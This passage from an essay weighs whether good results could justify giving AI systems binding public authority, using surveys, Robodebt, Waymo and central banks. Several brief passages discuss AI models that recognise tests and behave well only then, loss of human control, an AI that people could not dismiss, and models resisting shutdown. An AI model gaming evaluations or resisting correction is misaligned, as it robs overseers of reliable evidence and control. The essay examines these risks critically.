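- **Assessability:** nobody might be able to see how the system reached them.

Reading about the benefits alone raised people's average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also strengthened their feeling that they were losing control over what government does. On a scale from one to seven, this feeling rose from 4.14 when officials made decisions to about 4.5 when a beneficial AI system did. It rose to 5.36 when the text added that people might be unable to challenge decisions, so about 30 per cent of the total increase came from the beneficial AI system and the rest from the added risk. The other two risks had effects of about the same size.

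Reading about any of the three risks also lowered trust in government below its level when officials made the decisions, even though everyone had read about the benefits too. About two-thirds of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. However, the comparison is slightly unfair to AI because nobody read about human officials whose decisions people could not challenge, which might have alarmed them just as much.

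Wuttke and colleagues worry about "failure by success", in which people support AI in government because of early gains and discover only later what they have lost. If this happened, people would consent for a while because of the good results, but premise 2 requires lasting consent. The experiment makes this plausible, but it measured reactions to a single page of text and did not follow anyone over time.

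*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments in which 3,245 Finnish citizens and 842 senior administrators judged algorithmic decision-making in child protection, a more sensitive subject than tax. Both groups found it more legitimate when it was transparent and when a human had discretion over the decision, and the effects were larger among the administrators. Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht argue that giving people the reasons for a decision, without full transparency, may be enough for them to see it as legitimate.

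In *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, Lünich and Starke (2026) reviewed surveys from several countries. They found that perceived legitimacy depends on how well people think AI performs, whether it seems transparent, fair and accountable, and who gains and who loses. Answers also vary with culture and trust in institutions, and too little of the research covers countries outside Europe and North America.

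In the experiments, people were also consistently much happier with AI that supports a human decision-maker than with AI that replaces one. AI can even help people accept decisions that go against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system that interviewed people about their experiences of a policy issue and let others explore the answers. In an experiment with 181 people, all of whom faced a decision they disagreed with, those who explored the answers found the decision more legitimate. The sample was small, and a government could use such a tool to make people accept a bad decision without changing anything.

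### Asking whether AI should replace politicians

Most of these experiments describe AI systems with a limited job, but some pollsters have asked about much greater powers. In autumn 2025, Rasmussen Reports (2025) asked likely American voters under 40 about a proposal to take power away from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system control of most public policy. Forty-one per cent supported the proposal, 49 per cent opposed it and 10 per cent were unsure.

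The poll's wording probably raised support. Before answering, respondents heard that AI had made significant advances and that many Americans were unhappy with officials, agencies and politicians. They heard no argument against the proposal, which applied only if AI continued to improve. Respondents who were fed up with Congress could express that only by backing the AI system. According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), the poll's co-sponsor was a campaign website called StoppingSocialism.com.

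Some analysts told The Washington Times (2025) that the poll confirmed a growing belief among young people that AI could run public services better than bureaucrats. But one poll cannot show that a belief is growing, and this one included no question about who would run services better.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI. Of these, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The survey also asked how they would most like their communities to make decisions. Only 3.7 per cent chose an AI system deciding for them, 8.4 per cent chose a human deciding for them, and 49.7 per cent wanted to decide for themselves with an AI system that helped them understand the issues.

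So at least about nine in ten of the people who thought AI would decide better did not choose AI rule. They drew much the same distinction as Estlund, who denies that being right makes anyone the boss. Human representatives were not popular either, which suggests that many people did not want anyone to decide for them.

The survey then asked people to suppose that AI made more accurate decisions than humans. Even so, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. Most of these people therefore did not believe that good results give a right to rule, though they could be wrong. The participants were mostly young, urban and used to the internet, and do not represent any country's population.

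Outside politics, people also tend to want a human involved. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent wanted AI alone, 14 per cent wanted a human alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. However, the question included no drawback to having both. More people might choose AI alone if adding a human meant waiting another month for the result.

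| Who answered | What they could choose | Share choosing or favouring AI |
|---|---|---|
| US voters under 40 | Support or oppose giving AI control of most policy | 41% |
| People in 69 countries | Agree or disagree that AI could decide better than representatives | 36.6% |
| People in 69 countries | AI decides, a human decides, or they decide with AI's help, among other options | 3.7% as sole decision-maker |
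| Americans | AI, a human, or both read a medical scan | 3% alone |

Support for AI as the sole decision-maker is high when the only alternative is politicians and very low when people can keep the decision themselves. Small changes in the claim people are asked about also affect support. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 28 per cent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The same page reports that 58 per cent thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. But CleanTechnica (2026) quotes the organisation as saying that 58 per cent trust chatbots more than their representatives and 37 per cent think AI could decide better. The 58 per cent figure is probably about trust rather than whether AI could make better decisions.

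### Trust in AI and in the people who make it

People can prefer AI to politicians without trusting it much. In February 2026, 58 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI little or not at all, while about 35 per cent trusted it at least a fair amount. Soon afterwards, an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found that 26 per cent had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent a negative one (Fortune, 2026). In October, 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

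People trust AI companies less than they trust AI chatbots. Agnew reports from the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys that 36.9 per cent of people distrusted AI companies, while 15.5 per cent distrusted AI chatbots. In the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, family doctors and public research institutions were the only groups that people trusted more than chatbots. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most US voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's interest.

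Trust in chatbots is weak evidence that people would accept AI decision-making authority. A man who trusts a chatbot to explain his tax bill can ignore the answer if he dislikes it. He may feel differently about the company behind the chatbot once its system sets the bill, because somebody has to choose that system's aims.

Party loyalty also affects the answers. In another YouGov poll, Democrats were much more likely to say that AI was smarter than Republicans than to say it was smarter than Democrats, and Republicans gave the opposite answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in the government's ability to regulate AI in 2024, when a Democrat was president. By February 2026, with a Republican in office, Democrats were the less confident party. Changes in AI over those two years would not explain why the parties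 swapped places.

If support for rule by AI comes mainly from dislike of politicians, it may disappear when people get a government they like. Such support is not even specific support in Easton's sense, because the AI system has not yet delivered anything.

### Robodebt

Few people have lived under a modern AI system that could make binding decisions about them, but hundreds of thousands have dealt with older automated systems. The Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It piloted the scheme in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning.

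The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the system treated people as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the second half and truthfully reported that she was earning nothing. The system divided A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and assigned A$1,000 to each, including those when she had no work. This made it look as though she had claimed benefits she was not entitled to. To prove otherwise, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

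The government expected the scheme to save about A$4.8 billion. It claimed at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, and then had to repay most of the money it had collected. A royal commission later found that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

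Complaints became national news around the end of 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging a person's income could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing about the ruling. In an April 2017 report, the national ombudsman said the agency should communicate better and treat people more fairly, but did not challenge the legality of averaging.

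Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful unless the legislation changed. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, with the help of legal aid lawyers, took the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019, almost three years after the first wave of complaints, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2023 the royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

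### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved a learning algorithm, but also harsh rules that officials and judges applied themselves. The tax authority paid childcare benefit to working parents in advance. If officials later found a mistake, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded back the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

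In 2013, after a case of organised benefit fraud caused a public outcry, Dutch politicians demanded tougher checks. The money recovered was supposed to cover the cost of the extra work. That year, the tax authority began using an algorithm to score benefit claims for risk, and officials examined the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the algorithm treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials got no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

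In 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who had used the same childminding agency. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the authority had treated them unfairly and should compensate them, but the authority did not do so for years. Many parents appealed to the courts, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required full repayment.

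Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists published internal documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

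### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella, which a government agency had created with help from Microsoft, was already a virtual assistant on the state's website, helping people obtain official documents. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

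Diella, a computer program, is not legally a minister, because the Albanian constitution allows only people who could be members of parliament to hold that office. The president's decree instead made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, so if anyone has to answer for Diella's work, he does.

Diella's powers are also much smaller than the announcement suggested. On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new system of central purchasing. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026) says that technology will support every stage of the process but humans will keep making the decisions. It quotes a speech in which Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Diella is meant to collect companies' paperwork from more than 40 public registers and help officials write specifications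 and assess bids.

The economy minister hopes to bring AI into public procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026). So more than a year after its appointment, Diella had no visible record of awarding contracts. It kept its title, and Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) describes "Minister Diella" presenting the new system. A second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

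Rama also gave figures to show that procurement had improved. The share of tenders held without competition or prior notice fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. If these government figures are right, the improvement is large. But Diella was introduced near the end of that period, so most of the improvement must have come from human officials and new laws.

Albanian critics have focused on the people behind Diella. 24 Orë's *Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* reports that the agency that created it is under investigation for rigging tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle money. Whether or not that is true, an AI system cannot make tenders honest if dishonest people can control its inputs and actions. So far,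 Diella looks more like what Ding called performative governance than like rule by AI.

### Errors, appeals or the machine

The errors alone gave the victims of Robodebt and the Dutch tax authority good reason to object. Robodebt and the Dutch authority both told people they owed money when they did not, or that they owed far more than was fair. If the debts had been correct, there would probably have been no scandal. Many people might still have disliked the letters, but the government would have been legally in the right.

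The lack of an effective appeal made the errors much worse. Australians could go to a tribunal and Dutch parents could go to court, but one Robodebt victim's win did not help the next person, and Dutch judges supported the rule that was ruining families. People spent years telling officials about mistakes that the officials could have checked. This fits the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, in which the prospect of having no appeal disturbed people more than the AI system itself did.

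Automation can spread a bad rule that people wrote or a prejudice they share, so the machines were only part of the problem in Australia and the Netherlands. Australian officials had sometimes averaged people's incomes before 2015, but automation let the welfare agency pursue as many as 20,000 cases a week, up from about 20,000 a year. In the Netherlands, a clerk who picked files by hand could have sent parents the same bills. The algorithm added to the harm by directing suspicion at people without Dutch nationality.

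People seem to have some objection to machines as such. In the British experiment, AI reduced people's sense of control even when they had read only about its benefits, and in the German one, people tended to reject a budget that AI set alone. These effects come from imagined cases, however, and everyday experience may weaken them. Every year, most Norwegians accept with little fuss a tax return that the state's computers have filled in. But they can easily correct it, so their acceptance is a poor guide to how they would treat a system they could not correct.

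The Dutch case also casts doubt on the reassuring result that people accept AI when a human makes the final decision. Dutch officials reviewed the claims that the algorithm selected, but they did not know why it had selected them. Survey respondents who read that an official will approve each decision probably imagine an official with enough time and information to disagree. A government could have officials approve every decision without giving them either.

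These schemes also didn't immediately turn the general public against the governments responsible. Australia's governing coalition won the May 2019 election while Robodebt was still running, although it lost in 2022. In the Netherlands, Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in March 2021, two months after his government resigned over the scandal. Voters had many other things to consider, and most had never received one of the letters.

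A survey of the whole population would have had the same weakness, because most respondents would have had no reason to complain. Lünich and Starke note that the groups AI affects often see it differently from the general public. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, in which 47 per cent of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35 per cent of manufacturing and service workers. Executives are more likely than workers to choose such a system and less likely to receive its decisions. To find out whether people accept an AI authority, researchers would need to separately survey those it has refused, charged or investigated.

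## How far a good record can justify less human control

Step 4 of the argument from good outcomes is that where AI systems decide well, people may safely reduce human control over them. Whether this is safe depends largely on which kind of control they reduce. For example, a city could stop requiring officers to approve each housing allocation but keep the power to change the AI system's priorities or switch it off. Most arguments for less control support this limited step much better than any further reduction.

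### Why people want less control

Human overrides can make decisions worse. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations about releasing defendants before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A court might therefore make fewer mistakes if it let fewer judges overrule the algorithm, but if none of them could, it would lose the improvements that some judges make.

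It is also hard to supervise a machine well. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, studies cars that drive themselves while a person watches. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the monotony wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

Delaying a switch from human to AI control can lead to avoidable deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has estimated that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company also cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices. In the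 association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of American deaths a year.

Adkins thinks machines should earn trust by their results. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he argues that people should judge them by "consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by one viral video. This rule is sensible, but it requires some human control, because anyone who gives a system more freedom after good results must be able to take that freedom away after bad ones.

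Competition is another reason to delegate, because a country or company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. In 2021 the United States National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that defending against AI-enabled enemies without using AI would be "an invitation to disaster". Companies face similar pressure, and one that insisted on human review of every step might fall behind. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Burnham read out part of the letter in parliament, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

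This explains why people may give up control, but not why doing so would be safe. If every rival delegates to keep up, they may all end up with systems that none of them would have chosen. The American commission made an exception to its own argument by wanting only humans to be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, although a machine could decide faster.

### An AI that nobody could dismiss

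Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has made the more radical proposal that developers should make AI care for people as a mother cares for her baby. He proposes this because he expects AI to become more intelligent than humans and doubts that humans will be able to dominate it. He thinks a baby's hold over its mother is the only known case of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one (Fortune, 2025).

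Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother", as TechCentral.ie quotes him. He is deliberately proposing a system from which people could not withdraw their consent. They would depend entirely on its goodwill, a position Pettit calls domination.

A baby influences its mother through instincts that evolution produced, and nobody knows how to build a reliable equivalent into an AI system. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute states that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Human mothers are also subject to outside control. A court can take a child away from a mother who neglects it, but no court could remove people from the care of an AI system more powerful than the state.

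Hinton does not claim that AI has earned this position through good results. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that he thinks more powerful AI is inevitable and that he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. His idea makes most sense as a fallback in case control fails, and it gives people little reason to surrender control they still have.

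### Controlling the goal instead of the machine

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Power over things is not enough for this, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. Such power may not always be necessary either, because most people want a reliable supply of food and do not mind who or what schedules the lorries that deliver it.

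Chin and colleagues set out four requirements for this kind of control. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of the system they rely on must not have conflicting goals.

On this account, a council that wants families to live near their relatives has to find out how far away families are living and be able to act if the distances grow, but it does not have to approve any allocations itself. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level, such as individual allocations, and keep it at a higher one.

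This is a good argument against making officers sign every decision, but a much weaker one for giving up the power to correct or remove the system. Suppose residents decide that living near a good school now matters more than living near relatives. If the system keeps using the old priorities and nobody can change or replace it, residents cannot pursue their new goal through public housing. When an AI system makes the binding decisions, people need some control over the system to control the goal.

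Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, a danger that remains even when the AI is obedient. For example, a city whose system follows every instruction could still lose control of its housing if the software failed and the city no longer had any trained officers.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose auditors check 10,000 of the housing system's decisions and find no serious failures. If each decision has the same chance *p* of failing, and the decisions are independent of one another, the chance of *n* clean decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

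(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 clean decisions, the bound is 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03 per cent. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures per million decisions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditors would need about three million clean decisions.

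10,000 clean decisions are very good evidence that the system rarely makes ordinary errors. If human officers make a serious mistake in 1 per cent of cases, the system is almost certainly much better than they are. The city could reasonably stop checking every allocation.

However, officers also learn less when they check fewer decisions. If they review a random 500 of the next 10,000 decisions and find nothing wrong, the bound from that sample is 0.6 per cent, 20 times what it would be if they had reviewed all 10,000 and found nothing wrong. The city can build up evidence from samples over several years, but only if the system and its circumstances stay much the same.

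Rare disasters are harder to rule out. Suppose the system saves £100 per decision compared with the officers, but one decision in 50,000 leads to a disaster costing £10 million, such as moving hundreds of families into an unsafe building. The disasters cost an average of £200 per decision, so the city would be better off without the system. Yet the system has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through its first 10,000 decisions without a disaster, in which case the city would see only the £1 million in savings.

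The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. But all 10,000 decisions by one AI system share the same weaknesses, which would vary across 10,000 officers. A flaw that appears only in a recession could affect thousands of families at once, and no number of decisions made in good years would reveal it. For that kind of failure, it is better to count years than decisions. After ten years without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of one in any given year is still about 26 per cent.

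A good record is even less informative if the system can recognise a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did well in laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the problem. AI models can also sometimes tell when someone is testing them, and Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy treats this ability as a possible route to loss of control. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the 3/*n* bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

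### Waymo in November 2026

Few AI systems have a better public record than Waymo's cars. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had in the same cities.

An independent IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 also found fewer crashes than with human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less common, and crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police were 68 per cent less common. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

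On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them.

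The safety figures cover only surface streets, so the ban does not contradict them. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. Its cars also share their software, so when one misreads a construction zone, others may well do the same, as three did on the same day.

Waymo's software has also changed over those 271 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this point in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo answers that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for a useful comparison, and that it tests each new version before release. Combining the versions makes the average more precise but a less reliable guide to the version now on the road.

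Even this many miles are too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo car, the 3/*n* bound would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, only slightly below the national rate. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

The cars also get help from remote staff, who can give a car more information when it encounters something unusual. Waymo describes this help as part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. The record therefore reflects the cars and the staff together, and cannot show how well the cars would do without the staff.

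California could act quickly because Waymo needed its permission. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit. The cars can still use surface streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week across all its cities. The department will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Sataua notes that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and resumed them from late July.

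Withdrawing it also caused fairly little disruption because passengers could still take a car with a human driver. Officials therefore did not have to wait for a death before acting. The decision would have been much harder if no human drivers had been available.

Because of the ban, some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and some of them may be hurt in crashes that a Waymo car would have avoided. Without better freeway data, neither California nor Waymo can show whether the ban will prevent more injuries than it causes.

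Regulators may also struggle to notice the next problem. Companies have to report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate those competitors' crash rates. IIHS concludes that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Central banks and the euro crisis

Unlike a driverless taxi, which puts other road users at risk but has no authority over them, a central bank has authority, since its decisions affect everyone who borrows or saves in its currency. The Bank of England has set interest rates without needing ministers' approval since 1997, but the government still sets the inflation target, which is 2 per cent. The Bank publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee voted, and its governor must write a public letter to the finance minister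 when inflation is more than one percentage point off target. Parliament could take the power back by passing an ordinary law.

In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1 per cent. That year, for the first time in a survey that began in 1999, more people were dissatisfied than satisfied with the Bank's work. Politicians criticised the Bank but did not change its powers. Energy prices, which the Bank could not control, had caused much of the inflation. The Bank's authority may also have survived because elected politicians could have ended it and chose not to. Claassen and Magalhães similarly suggest that support for democracy survives because voters can replace the government.

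The European Central Bank is harder to correct. It chooses its own definition of stable prices, and its independence is guaranteed by a treaty that the member states can change only if they all agree.

| | Bank of England | European Central Bank | Waymo on California's freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits of the task | The government | A treaty, with details left to the bank | A state regulator |
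| Who can take the power back | Parliament, by ordinary law | All the member states together | The regulator, by changing a permit |
| Who could do the job instead | The finance ministry, as before 1997 | National central banks, after leaving the euro | Human drivers |

Before the euro crisis, many Europeans accepted the European Union's institutions largely because they associated them with peace, trade and growth. Trust in the EU then fell from 57 per cent in 2007 to 31 per cent in 2013, according to the EU's Eurobarometer surveys. Trust in national governments also fell, so people did not blame the EU alone.

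Greeks found out how hard it was to withdraw consent. By 2013 more than a quarter of the Greek workforce was unemployed. In a referendum in July 2015, 61 per cent of voters rejected the terms offered by the country's lenders. About a week later, their government accepted terms that were at least as harsh. Refusing would probably have forced Greece out of the euro, which most Greeks wanted to keep.

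Trust in the EU recovered as the crisis passed, reaching 52 per cent in 2025. Support based on results can therefore return when results improve. But a recovery ten years later did not help Greeks who wanted a different policy in 2015.

### Conditions for delegating authority

These cases suggest five conditions under which people could give an AI system binding authority and stop approving its individual decisions:

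1. People who answer to the public set the system's aims and can change them.
2. Somebody independent measures its results, including near misses, often enough to notice a fault early.
3. Society could survive and repair the worst failure the system might plausibly cause.
4. A good record counts only for the kind of work, the conditions and the version of the system that produced it.
5. A public body can restrict or end the authority without the system's cooperation, and somebody else can do the work in the meantime.

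The third condition limits what any record can justify, because a record provides so little evidence about rare disasters. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes a similar rule, in which people grant AI systems less autonomy when the work is riskier. A system could work alone on routine tasks such as data entry, and could make proposals under human supervision for moderately risky work such as content moderation. For high-risk work such as surgery, it would only support a human who made the final decision.

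Requiring human control over every high-risk decision might do harm. Driving is high-risk, but putting a person in charge of every manoeuvre would probably lead to more crashes. The level of risk matters less than whether the harm from one failure stays limited and whether officials can stop the next one. A car crash is terrible for the people in it, but a regulator can take the whole self-driving fleet off the road the next day. Nobody could contain the harm that way after an AI system had launched a missile.

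A good record does least to relax the fifth condition. Ten good years are weak evidence that the whole system won't fail at once, and if it did, the city would need trained housing officers. Keeping some of them costs money every year, and the expense looks more wasteful the longer the system works well. The city could have these officers run one district for a month each year, to keep up their skills and to find out whether it could manage without the system.

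If all five conditions hold, the case for fewer human overrides is strong, because an officer who changes good allocations on a hunch gives residents no useful protection.

### Two proposals from 2026

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

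These rules address part of the fifth condition, because a public body cannot easily end a system's authority if the system resists. The draft also acknowledges that a model that stops at a rule will sometimes leave useful work undone. But a city also needs the legal right to order a shutdown and staff who can take over, and a company cannot provide either by writing rules for its models. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, outsiders would have to test whether the models follow it, because of the gap between intention and behaviour that the AI Security Institute described.

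*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out British Prime Minister Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

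Incident reporting and independent checks would help with the second condition. Waymo's trouble in construction zones shows why reports should cover near misses, and IIHS's difficulties show why they should include how much each system is used. The term "human intervention" is less precise, because it could mean either a regulator who can take a system out of service or an official who approves four hundred decisions a day without reading them.

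An international agreement also addresses the argument about rivals better than one country's rules could. A government that keeps people in charge has less to fear from competition if its rivals promise to do the same. The governments would need a way to check that everyone kept the promise, since a country could gain by secretly delegating decisions to AI.

The compact would still need national laws behind it, because a G20 declaration cannot take a system out of service. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways within a week of the November incidents because state law already required the company to have a permit. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, although it faces pressure in parliament for stronger oversight at home.

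## How AI could make public consent unnecessary

A government that promises to keep humans in control of AI needs a reason to keep that promise when it becomes inconvenient. Rulers have usually had some reason to take the public seriously, because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders, and people could refuse. If AI did those jobs, a government could stay in power without the public's cooperation and would need its consent much less.

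### Why rulers have needed the public

King Charles I of England dissolved Parliament in 1629 and ruled without it for eleven years. He called it back in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots, and within a year Parliament made him accept a law requiring it to meet at least every three years. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against East Germany's government. The armed forces waiting for them did not shoot, partly because no clear order came from Berlin and local officials did not want a massacre. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

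*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence large institutions explicitly, by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because institutions that depend on human work cannot stray too far from what people will tolerate. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

Rulers' need for workers may partly explain why governments justified by their results have served people at all. South Korea's generals wanted economic growth, which required millions of educated workers, and some of those workers later joined the protests against military rule. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as countries where an autocracy's investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. A dictator with AI workers could get the same growth without creating an educated middle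 class able to make demands.

Being depended on has never guaranteed people decent treatment. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, yet used violence to make them work. But even a brutal ruler had to keep enough people alive, fed and loyal to run the country.

### Taxes, force and law

Most governments get much of their money from people's work. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue in the United States comes from labour. Payroll taxes provide about 36 per cent of the total and individual income taxes about 49 per cent. Roughly four-fifths of the income tax comes from wages and retirement income. A government with this budget loses money when its people are too ill or badly educated to work. If AI systems produced most of the country's income, the government might gain more from looking after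 power stations and data centres than from looking after its people.

At first, however, automation could leave governments short of money. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled its effects in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, machines' share of tasks rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. The economy grows by 12 per cent, but tax revenue grows more slowly. If public services expand as much as people want, by 11.3 per cent, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of GDP. To avoid that at current tax rates, governments would have to limit the expansion to 7.3 per cent.

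Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI profits and sharing the money out, but they warn that this shifts the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on the government for income, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxes on spending. People would then formally remain taxpayers, but if the money they spent had come from the state, the tax would only take some of it back.

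This argument assumes that labour's share of income will fall substantially. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, rejects that forecast and advises governments against changing the tax base in response to it. Researchers also disagree about whether the share has already fallen. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, while Korinek and Lockwood say it has declined in recent decades.

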